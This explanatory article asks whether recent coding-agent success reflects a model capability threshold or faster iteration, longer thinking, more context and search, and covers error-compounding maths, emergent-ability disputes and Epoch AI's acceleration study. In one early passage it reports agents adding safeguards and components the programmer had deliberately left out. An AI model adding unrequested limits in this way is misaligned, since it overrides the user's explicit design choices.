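# Why ideas that failed with earlier language models now work: a capability threshold, or faster iteration and more context?

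## What is being asked, and which explanations compete?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. In 2023 and 2024, people tried using them to do long programming jobs unsupervised and to solve open problems in mathematics, and mostly failed. Much the same ideas began to work in 2025 and 2026, and people disagree about why. The models may have crossed a threshold of ability. They may instead have benefited from longer thinking, faster trial and error against automatic checks, better access to information, or the large number of combinations of known ideas that a computer can try.

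The most detailed accounts come from programmers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The programmer Simon Willison defines a coding agent on his weblog as a system in which a language model writes code and other tools then run or test it, in a loop. In his post, which Willison (2026) reprinted, Karpathy credited the models with higher quality, long-term coherence and tenacity. He gave the example of a dashboard for analysing video: he typed the task in plain English, the agent worked alone for 30 minutes, and he had something that would have taken him a weekend three months before (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

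Four months earlier he had held nearly the opposite view. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said agents "just don't work" and that he preferred autocomplete, where the programmer starts a line and the model finishes it. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT-like system from start to finish, and agents had been little help. They kept trying to add a standard component he had left out on purpose, called outdated functions and added safeguards he did not need.

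How far Karpathy reversed himself depends on what he meant by an agent. In October he meant something like an employee or an intern. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted at the time that programmers like himself use the word differently. In February Karpathy did not claim that agents had reached that standard, and he still wanted a human to supply direction, judgement and taste. But he did change his mind about code. He went from about 80% manual work in November to 80% agent work in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The dashboard is not a very hard test, since he had already said in October that agents coped well with common kinds of code. Nanochat is a harder one, and by March 2026 Willison was describing a system of Karpathy's in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments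 to find better ways of training nanochat. So an agent had become useful on the program where agents had failed him. But it now also had measured results to work from, new software around it and probably a newer model, and it is hard to say which of these made the difference.

### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a company's 300,000-line billing program occasionally charges a customer twice. When the payment service responds slowly, one part of the program resends the request, and another part, in a different file, fails to recognise the repeat. Nobody at the company knows the cause yet. An engineer asks a language model to fix the bug.

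A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, over a very large body of text. Karpathy told Patel that the network picks up two separate things from this training, knowledge and general procedures for solving problems. Given the engineer's request, a base model will continue it the way such texts usually continue, which may be with a plausible repair but may equally be with more customer complaints.

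A reasoning model has been trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought is intermediate text such as "the charge function runs once per request, so who calls it twice?" Willison (2025) writes in *2025*, his review of that year, that the practice took off in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. As Karpathy describes the method, the model makes perhaps hundreds of attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks which attempts are correct. The training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and discourages the rest. He considers this crude because a successful attempt may contain several wrong turns, and the training rewards those too. The method also needs answers that a computer can check, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming.

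The context is the material a model can read while it works: the engineer's request, the files it has opened, search results, and its own earlier steps. Karpathy compares it to working memory, and what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model's answers about a book will be roughly right from training alone, and much better with the relevant chapter in its context. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B stores about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text and about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. The amount stored doesn't measure understanding, so the ratio should not carry much weight, but it does show why a model can have learned a great deal about billing programs in general and nothing useful about this one.

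The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools (for searching the code, opening a file and running the program), manages what enters the context, and decides when to retry or stop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, although people often use those names for the harness and model together. The last part is the verifier, an automatic check of the answer. Here it would be a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the billing code and report any failure. If one of those tests imitates a slow payment service and counts the charges, the agent can check whether its repair works, but without such a test, a useless repair can pass.

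### What changed at the end of 2025

Willison has collected posts since then under the label of a November 2025 inflection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released several versions of GPT-5.1 the same month. A year later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Claude Code was already nine months old by that November. He had not relied on it because he had to correct it too often, but with Opus 4.5 its first result was generally right. This is close to a natural experiment, and it favours the model as the explanation.

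This is a loose experiment, however, because the harnesses were changing too. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported landing 259 sets of code changes in thirty days that December, according to *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, an essay from the same week. According to *The New Bottleneck*, the code editor Cursor released a version in late October that could run eight agents at once on the same program, and in November Google announced a rival built for managing several agents. The programmer Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", and a user probably can't be more precise than that.

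Token budgets and context grew in the same weeks. On 19 November OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a new top thinking setting, called "xhigh". OpenAI also said it had trained the model to work across several context windows by compaction, in which the agent prunes its history as the context fills up, keeps what matters and continues, for millions of tokens if necessary. Willison noted that Claude Code already did something similar, so part of what was new was training a model for it.

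Users also changed. The December holidays gave many programmers, including Willison, time to try the new tools at the same time. Cherny observed that new colleagues often got the most out of the model because they had no memories of older models' limits. Experience with the models still varies widely. In *Joy & Curiosity #105*, Thorsten Ball writes of people who have spent fewer than a hundred thousand tokens on the latest models and conclude that agents cannot write code, while others use billions in a week.

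Because so much changed at once, people who noticed the improvement struggle to say what caused it. By January 2026, Claude Code was writing about 90% of the programmer Nolan Lawson's code. In *AI tribalism* (2026), he wrote that he had "no idea if it was Opus 4.5 or reinforcement learning" or just the clever design of Claude Code, "but some threshold was reached". Karpathy's explanation changed within a month. In a December post quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, he felt he could be ten times more powerful if he properly strung together what had become available over the past year. He listed subagents, memory, permissions, plugins and a dozen other harness parts, and his failure to combine them properly felt like a "skill issue". A month later he thought the models had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" and that their intelligence had got ahead of the tools and working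 habits around them. These views are compatible, since a better model can make old tools worth learning, but they point to different causes.

### Five explanations of one repaired bug

Say that an agent of 2024 failed to repair the double charge and an agent of 2026 succeeds.

Perhaps the new model is more capable. If so, given the same files, tools, harness and number of tokens and attempts, it would connect the repeated request with the missing check, and the old model would not. The strong version of this explanation is a capability threshold, a level of the model's own ability above which a whole class of tasks goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, with everything else equal. Willison's later account leans towards training as the source of the improvement. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (sahilds1, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which he said that OpenAI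 and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning.

Another possible explanation is that the new agent thinks for longer. On this view, the old model considered two possible causes and settled on the wrong one, but would have reached the right one with room for a chain of thought ten times as long. The model's underlying ability need not have changed much. Computation spent when a model is in use, whether on longer chains of thought or on more attempts, is called test-time compute. This explanation is not fully separate from the model's ability, because models learned to make good use of long chains of thought through training. Longer thinking also does not always help much. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76.5% at the "high" setting and 77.9% at "xhigh" on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug repairs.

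A third explanation is iteration, meaning repeated attempts within one task, each informed by feedback on the last. An agent can write a poor repair, run the tests, read the error message, and try again, so it doesn't have to start from the right idea. Lawson does this by hand. A separate bug-finding program inspects Claude's code, and he passes the findings back to Claude, which makes the corrections. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, automated the loop in March 2026 on Liquid, open-source software that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. His agent ran around 120 experiments, and the result was 53% faster on his benchmarks. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without the project's 974 automatic tests. If iteration is the right explanation, most of the gain should disappear without such tests.

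The old agent may also have failed because it lacked information. Perhaps it reasoned well enough but never opened the second file, or never saw the log that shows the duplicate charges. Karpathy's experience in October gives this explanation some support, since he got surprisingly good answers when he pasted all of nanochat into GPT-5 Pro. It also gives a reason for doubt, because the agents that pushed the standard component on him presumably had his code in view and still could not get past the usual way of doing things.

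Finally, the agent may try very many combinations of known ideas. Programmers have standard remedies for repeated requests, such as giving each request a number, locking the customer's record, or refusing a second charge within a minute. An agent can try hundreds of variants and combinations of these until one passes the tests. Unlike iteration, this doesn't require learning from one attempt to the next, only varied attempts and a way to recognise success. Proponents of this explanation say the agent needed no insight into the bug. Willison takes a similar view of the strongest models of mid-2026, saying that with a clear goal and the right tools they can solve a problem "with brute force". There is the same dispute over the models' recent solutions to open mathematical problems, one of which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks.

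### Two ambiguous phrases

"Faster iteration" often means the loop just described, in which an agent runs a test, reads the result and tries again within minutes. Some people mean the pace at which laboratories release models, which has also quickened. GPT-4 led for about a year on an index of capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The steps between leaders have also become smaller.

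The pace of releases can distort what people remember, though it doesn't help an agent that is stuck on the billing bug this afternoon. Someone who tries the tools twice a year sees several small improvements at once, and they feel like one large one. Chris Ashworth, who runs a company that makes software for theatres, said in January 2026 that he had thought the tools were garbage every time he checked in over the previous two years, but that this time it was astonishing. Many programmers checked in during the same holiday, so their reports of a sudden change in December are less independent than they look.

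"Threshold" is more ambiguous, because it has at least three meanings in this debate. One is a jump in measured ability, seen as a break in a curve that had been rising smoothly. Testimony cannot establish such a jump. METR, a research organisation, measures models' time horizons, meaning the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A commenter under *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* ran a standard statistical test for breaks on METR's data. The test found a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five, and none afterwards. The lack of a later break is weak evidence against a jump in November, because Opus 4.5 was only a month old and the data had hardly any points after it.

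It can also mean a usefulness threshold, the success rate at which handing over a task starts to save time. Suppose the engineer would need 60 minutes to repair the bug by hand, and 40 minutes to describe it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, she still has to do the repair by hand. With a success rate of p, delegation takes her 40 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average, which is less than 60 only when p is above two thirds. She loses four minutes per task at 60% and saves two at 70%, so an improvement of ten points takes her from never delegating to always delegating. Willison's account fits this meaning best. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (September 2026), he called the November models incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line", from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use.

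The remaining meaning is a newly solvable set, made up of problems on which the success rate was close to zero and no longer is. Willison (2026) seems to describe this when he wrote in January of "much harder coding problems" opening up. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said testers found tasks within reach that had been nearly impossible for its predecessor a few weeks earlier. A usefulness threshold and a newly solvable set can appear together or separately. An agent whose success rate on routine repairs rises from 60% to 70% changes an engineer's daily work without solving anything new, while solving a famous problem once in a thousand attempts has no effect on that work.

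Willison has since reported two more inflection points. The first came in June and July 2026, with the "brute force" models. Willison (2026) announced the second in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, and limited it to computer games made without looking at the code. In August he had Claude Fable 5 build a game that looked right but played very poorly. In October he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a different game a lot more fun, and it did. He credits the model with appearing to understand fun, but he also says it spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing, so a new model and a lot of iteration again arrived together. Three inflection points in a year, each for a different kind of work, look more like continuing improvement that makes one task after another possible than like a single threshold in the models.

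### Why "which one?" may be the wrong question

The factors behind the five explanations can multiply one another's effects. For example, an old model might repair the double charge in 5% of attempts and a new one in 20%. If the tests recognise a correct repair without error, ten independent attempts raise the old model's success rate to 40% and the new one's to 89%. These figures come from the formula for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of a single attempt.

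The better model alone adds 15 points, ten attempts alone add 35, and the two together add 84, so about 34 points come only from combining them. If we count the model first, it gets credit for 15 points and the extra attempts for 69, but if we count the attempts first, they get 35 and the model gets 49. Both calculations are correct, so these figures alone don't determine how much credit each should get.

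The example overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because real attempts tend to share the same mistakes and real tests miss things. But it does show how one missing part can keep the others from helping. If the success rate is zero because the agent cannot see the second file, a thousand attempts are no better than one. If there are no tests, the agent can produce ten candidate repairs but has no way to choose among them. An improvement in whatever was blocking the agent can therefore look like the whole cause, even though the same improvement would have achieved little a year earlier. It is more useful to ask how much each factor adds while the others stay fixed, and which one is the bottleneck for a given kind of task.

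Forecasters need those answers because the explanations imply different futures. Lawson thinks the models no longer have to improve, since the breakthrough has happened and only needs more tinkering. That could be true if most of the gain comes from harnesses and iteration, but it would be badly wrong if each new use has to wait for a better model. The explanations also imply different costs. Companies were already expressing surprise at their bills in 2026, and an advance that depends on using more tokens for every task will not become cheap the way a better-trained model might.

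| If most of the gain comes from | Main cost | Likely limit | Where it should spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | Training; each use can stay cheap | Whatever slows training | Widely, including work without automatic checks |
| Longer thinking | Tokens on every hard task | Diminishing returns | Problems that reward long deliberation |
| Trial with feedback | Attempts, and running the checks | Missing or weak verifiers | Fields with quick, trustworthy checks |
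| More information | Gathering records and granting access | Knowledge that nobody has written down | Organisations with good records |
| Many combinations | A search that grows with the number of parts | Problems that need a new idea | Fields with many known methods and a clear test of success |

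## Can steady improvement look like a threshold?

In the spring of 2023, programmers began to run GPT-4 in a loop and give it goals instead of questions. The best known of these autonomous agents was Auto-GPT, which would pursue whatever goal the user set, according to the project page of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*. The model proposed an action, such as a web search or some code to run. The software carried it out and added the result to a history of messages, which the model read before proposing the next action. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, by an investor who went through the code, also describes a workspace for files and a second call in which the model criticised its own action.

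A reviewer for Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with Auto-GPT and its rival BabyAGI and found no practical task that they did well. The agents could break a goal into sensible subtasks but often failed to carry them out. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes them repeating one task endlessly, or inventing a step and getting stuck because they had little feedback from outside.

Today's coding agents run much the same loop as Auto-GPT, but both the models and the harnesses have improved since. There is some evidence that the model matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compares 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed. A stricter test would be to run a 2026 model in Auto-GPT's original code. Success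 would show that the model had improved, but not that it had improved suddenly, because an agent can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding while its model improves at a steady rate.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the agent needs 100 steps to repair the double charge in the billing program, counting every search, edit and test. Each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and a single error ruins the repair. The probability that n steps all succeed is then p^n. For 100 steps, p = 0.98 gives a success rate of 13%, p = 0.995 gives 61%, and p = 0.999 gives 90%. The engineer sees an agent that used to fail and now works, although the model's success rate on each step has only risen from 98% to 99.9%.

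The table starts with errors on 8% of steps and halves that rate in each row.

| Steps with an error | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% | about 0 |
| 4% | 66% | 2% | about 0 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | about 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125% | 99% | 88% | 29% |

The model improves by the same factor in each row. Tasks of 100 steps look hopeless for the first two rows, then their success rate rises from 2% to 61% in three halvings. By then, 10-step tasks have mostly worked for a while, and 1,000-step tasks still look out of reach. Steady improvement therefore produces a series of apparent thresholds, one for each task length. This is at least compatible with Willison's three inflection points in a year.

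In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a task can be ln(s)/ln(p) steps long before the success rate drops to s. For a 50% success rate, that is 34 steps when p = 0.98, 69 when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. They conclude that short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't, because gaining the last few tenths of a percentage point in accuracy barely changes the score on a short test but greatly increases the length of task a model can complete.

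The calculation so far is too pessimistic because agents can repair errors. If an agent repairs 80% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 2% to 0.4% per step. A model with p = 0.98 then performs like one with p = 0.996, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 13% to 67%. This gain doesn't require a better model. A test suite that exposes 80% of errors could be enough, provided the model can fix the errors it exposes.

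### When one error leads to the next

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in real runs they are not. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. In the programming and computer-use runs, every step was labeled correct or incorrect. In programming, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, where the agents solved tasks in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

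Because errors cluster like this, p^n can underestimate the chance of finishing a long task without an error if p is an average over all steps. With the programming figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs (the average length for programming) would contain none. With clustering, about 43% would.

Whether agents recover from a first mistake depends heavily on their environment. They still solved the task in 72% of such runs in programming and 19% in computer use. The programming agents' own reasoning missed the first mistake in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages alerted them to their mistakes. These are shares of runs, not errors, but they suggest that the 80% repair rate above is optimistic for programming and far too high for work with less feedback.

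Even when the evidence is there, agents may ignore it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error behind the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The exact percentages may be off because a model did the annotation, but Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels.

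The software company Postman tested the multiplication in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models jobs that involved calls to simulated online services, both as single subtasks and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the success rates on single subtasks predicts a success rate of 41.4% on the longest chains, but the models achieved 74.4%. Some of this gap is due to the grading, which checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. Successful runs on the longest chains typically made just 14 calls, so they had fewer than 20 steps to get right. The other likely reason is that a model that succeeds at the early part of a job tends to succeed at the rest.

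### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, applied a version of the formula to METR's results on 170 tasks. He replaced steps with the minutes a person would need for the task. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord calls this amount the agent's half-life, the term used for radioactive decay, and it equals the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

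Under this model, the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's paper reports that the 80% horizons of language models in general are between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons, a somewhat worse fit. People did not follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

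In February 2026, Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve showed the rate falling as a task goes on for every model in METR's data. If that is right, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Over the years, the shape of the curve changed little while the overall failure rate dropped. This fits steady improvement quite well, since newer models seem to fail less often but in much the same pattern.

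But METR's curve cannot show how an agent's failure rate changes within a task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and mixing them makes a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Say an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of one kind of task and a 10% chance in each minute of another, and both kinds are equally common. It succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks and 47% of twenty-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 63% success at ten minutes would mean only 39% at twenty. The actual figure is higher because most of the longer tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this problem in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of the kinds people have been fitting can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

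Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, it is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the rate rises, success at the 60-minute task is less likely. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no good evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer dataset, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people directly. The result also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and a task's difficulty for an agent may instead grow faster than the time a person needs. Because AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code for this single-author preprint, it is for now a good reason to doubt that the rate falls,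 but only weak evidence that it rises.

In experiments that control the steps directly, models do get worse as they go on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or knowledge from training. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns also declined. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models handled long records better but were still susceptible to the planted mistakes.

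The reasoning models' accuracy in this experiment stayed stable even when the whole record was wrong. In another version, the researchers measured the longest sum a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six numbers when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and an ordinary program does it without error. But these results are hard to describe as a slightly higher p, and they suggest that reasoning training changed how errors spread as well as how often they occur.

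Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a decline within runs too, mostly in older and smaller models. A p^n curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. In one task, models had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with sixteen. The formula would have predicted about 76% for sixteen. So p^n often predicts success rates that are too high or too low. The argument about apparent thresholds requires only that many things must go right in a long task, not that the exact formula holds.

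### When delegation starts to pay

Smooth improvement can also cause an abrupt change when it crosses the usefulness threshold, the success rate above which delegating a task saves time. This threshold equals the time spent on prompting and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand, which is why the 60-minute repair, with 40 minutes of prompting and checking, needed a success rate above two thirds. If prompting and checking took only 15 minutes, the threshold would be 25%.

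The two effects reinforce each other. For the 100-step repair, the success rate passes 25% when errors per step fall below about 1.4%. With errors on 2% of steps, delegating takes the engineer 67 minutes on average, seven more than doing the job herself. At 1% it takes her 53 minutes, and at 0.5% it takes 39. Halving the error rate once, from 2% to 1%, may well be enough for her to start delegating.

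She may also change them when the model hasn't improved at all. If better tests cut her prompting and checking from 15 minutes to five, delegation saves time once the agent succeeds just over 8% of the time. The threshold rises if she misses failures, which is a real risk because the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed programming and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined. Suppose she misses one failure in five, and each one takes five hours of her time later. With the original 15 minutes of prompting and checking, delegation then saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 58% of the time.

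Models with similar abilities can fall on opposite sides of such a threshold. Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at each task. The weakest model solved 85% of the tasks at least once, and the strongest solved 92%. The share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. The models differed mostly in how reliably they solved tasks that nearly all of them could solve.

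### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about what happens when models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition stayed near zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

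Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so the chance of a correct answer is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, multiplied by itself once for each further digit. On a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also detected some accuracy in small models that had seemed to have none. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, had appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

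Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains on long answers, but they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also appeared on multiple-choice questions that don't require long answers. Partial credit can also mislead in practice, because a bill with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. For a user, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. The jump in usefulness is then real, but it is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

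Some thresholds remain even when scoring gives partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token, instead of by their size. On some tasks, including the exam questions in the benchmark MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved gradually as it fell further. The same pattern appeared when the researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount.

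*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and more abrupt change. During a short period of training, models developed a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. At the same time, the models suddenly got better at using their context, and the loss itself showed a visible bump. The scoring is very unlikely to have caused this, because loss gives partial credit on every token. Models can therefore change abruptly, but a jump in a pass-or-fail score is poor evidence that a model has done so.

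### What a sudden change in practice can show

When programmers such as Karpathy switched in December 2025 from writing most of their code to delegating it, they showed that agents had become reliable enough, and their work easy enough to check, for delegation to be worthwhile. This limits how often the agents could have been failing. An agent that completes half of its 100-step tasks must have an effective error rate below about 0.7% per step. But this rate counts only the errors that remain after repairs, so it reflects the model, harness and tests together. We also can't infer from it how high the rate was a few months earlier.

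The engineer couldn't distinguish a genuine capability threshold from steady improvement by looking at finished repairs. The examples above give every step the same p, but in real tasks some steps are much harder than others. Suppose 99 of the steps in the billing repair each succeed 99.9% of the time, but the old model never detects that the two files define a repeated request differently, so its success rate is zero. If a new model gets that one step right 90% of the time, the success rate rises to about 82%, which would be a genuine capability threshold for that repair.

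The old model's failures would be different in the two cases, though. If it made too many small errors, they would be scattered across its runs, it would occasionally succeed, and more attempts would help. If it lacked one essential ability, it would keep failing at the same place however many times it tried. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, which went wrong gradually. The other runs had one, but it could have been caused by either a chance slip or a missing ability, and only repeated runs of the same task would show which.

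## Did measured progress speed up when reasoning models arrived?

Most long-running measures of AI ability show faster progress since about 2024, the year OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most careful test, compares eight possible patterns of progress with four sets of results and finds that progress sped up in three of the four sets.

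### Four measures and eight curves

Two of the four measures, METR's 50% time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), already existed. The ECI is Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Epoch AI built the other two measures for the study, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

To put the mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model's chance of answering correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, as on the ECI. The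 size of a point is arbitrary, so a rate in points per year is only useful for comparison with other rates on the same scale.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress (for time horizons, a constant doubling time). Another was a line that could bend once. Five curved upwards, ranging from one that accelerates very slowly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The last was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

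A flexible curve can always fit past scores well, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later scores. It fitted the curves to models released before a certain date, measured the prediction errors over the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index combined. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

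On each measure taken alone, some of the upward curves fit about as well as the pair of lines, so a gradual acceleration remains possible. Hindsight also favored the pair of lines, since Epoch AI already suspected that reasoning models had sped up progress.

Epoch AI has since updated the ECI part with data up to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

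### Could more frequent releases look like faster progress?

Suppose the best models inside the labs improve by a steady 12 points a year. If the labs release a model once a year, the best public model is six points behind on average. If they release one every month, it is half a point behind. The change from yearly to monthly releases therefore gives the best public model an extra 5.5 points on average, even though the models inside the labs are improving no faster.

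Epoch AI guarded against this by preparing the data in four ways. The usual method keeps only models that set a record on release. Another keeps only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a laboratory can't add data points by releasing minor variants. A daily series of the best available score gives every month the same weight, however many models came out. The most useful version for this problem joins each record to the next with a straight line. In the example, the yearly and monthly releases would then lie on the same line, rising 12 points a year. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions.

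None of these methods can detect whether laboratories began releasing finished models sooner. But at the old rate of 6 points a year, laboratories would have had to cut the wait before release by more than two years to produce the extra gains on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, which is hard to believe.

### The measure that did not speed up

In one WeirdML task, the model gets 1,000 examples, each with 512 points on a plane. Some of the points form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape and finishes within two minutes on a modest graphics card. It gets five attempts and no outside tools. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best.

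WeirdML may show no acceleration because the recent gains depend on iteration and outside tools, most of which it removes. In that case, the newest models should pull further ahead when given a hundred attempts and a full set of tools. Epoch AI suggests instead that laboratories have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under limits as tight as WeirdML's. If so, a laboratory could produce the missing acceleration by training on five-attempt problems, with the limits unchanged.

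The WeirdML result may also need no explanation, because Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the scores into time horizons and finds that they doubled about every five months, with no visible change in the growth rate. Nobody had timed people on the tasks, so four language models estimated how long people would need. On the three tasks the creator also estimated, the models' estimates were three to eight times higher than the creator's.

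*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a horizon of 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 6.2 hours for o1-preview three months later. The horizon doubled roughly every five months before this jump and roughly every six and a half months after it. So WeirdML may have had the one-off jump without the faster growth that followed elsewhere. That would make sense if writing out a chain of thought helps even with few attempts, while later gains depended more on tools and feedback. But this is little more than a guess, because there are only three models before the jump.

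Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that showed a speedup mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI labs have worked hard on both, and progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

### How fast are time horizons growing?

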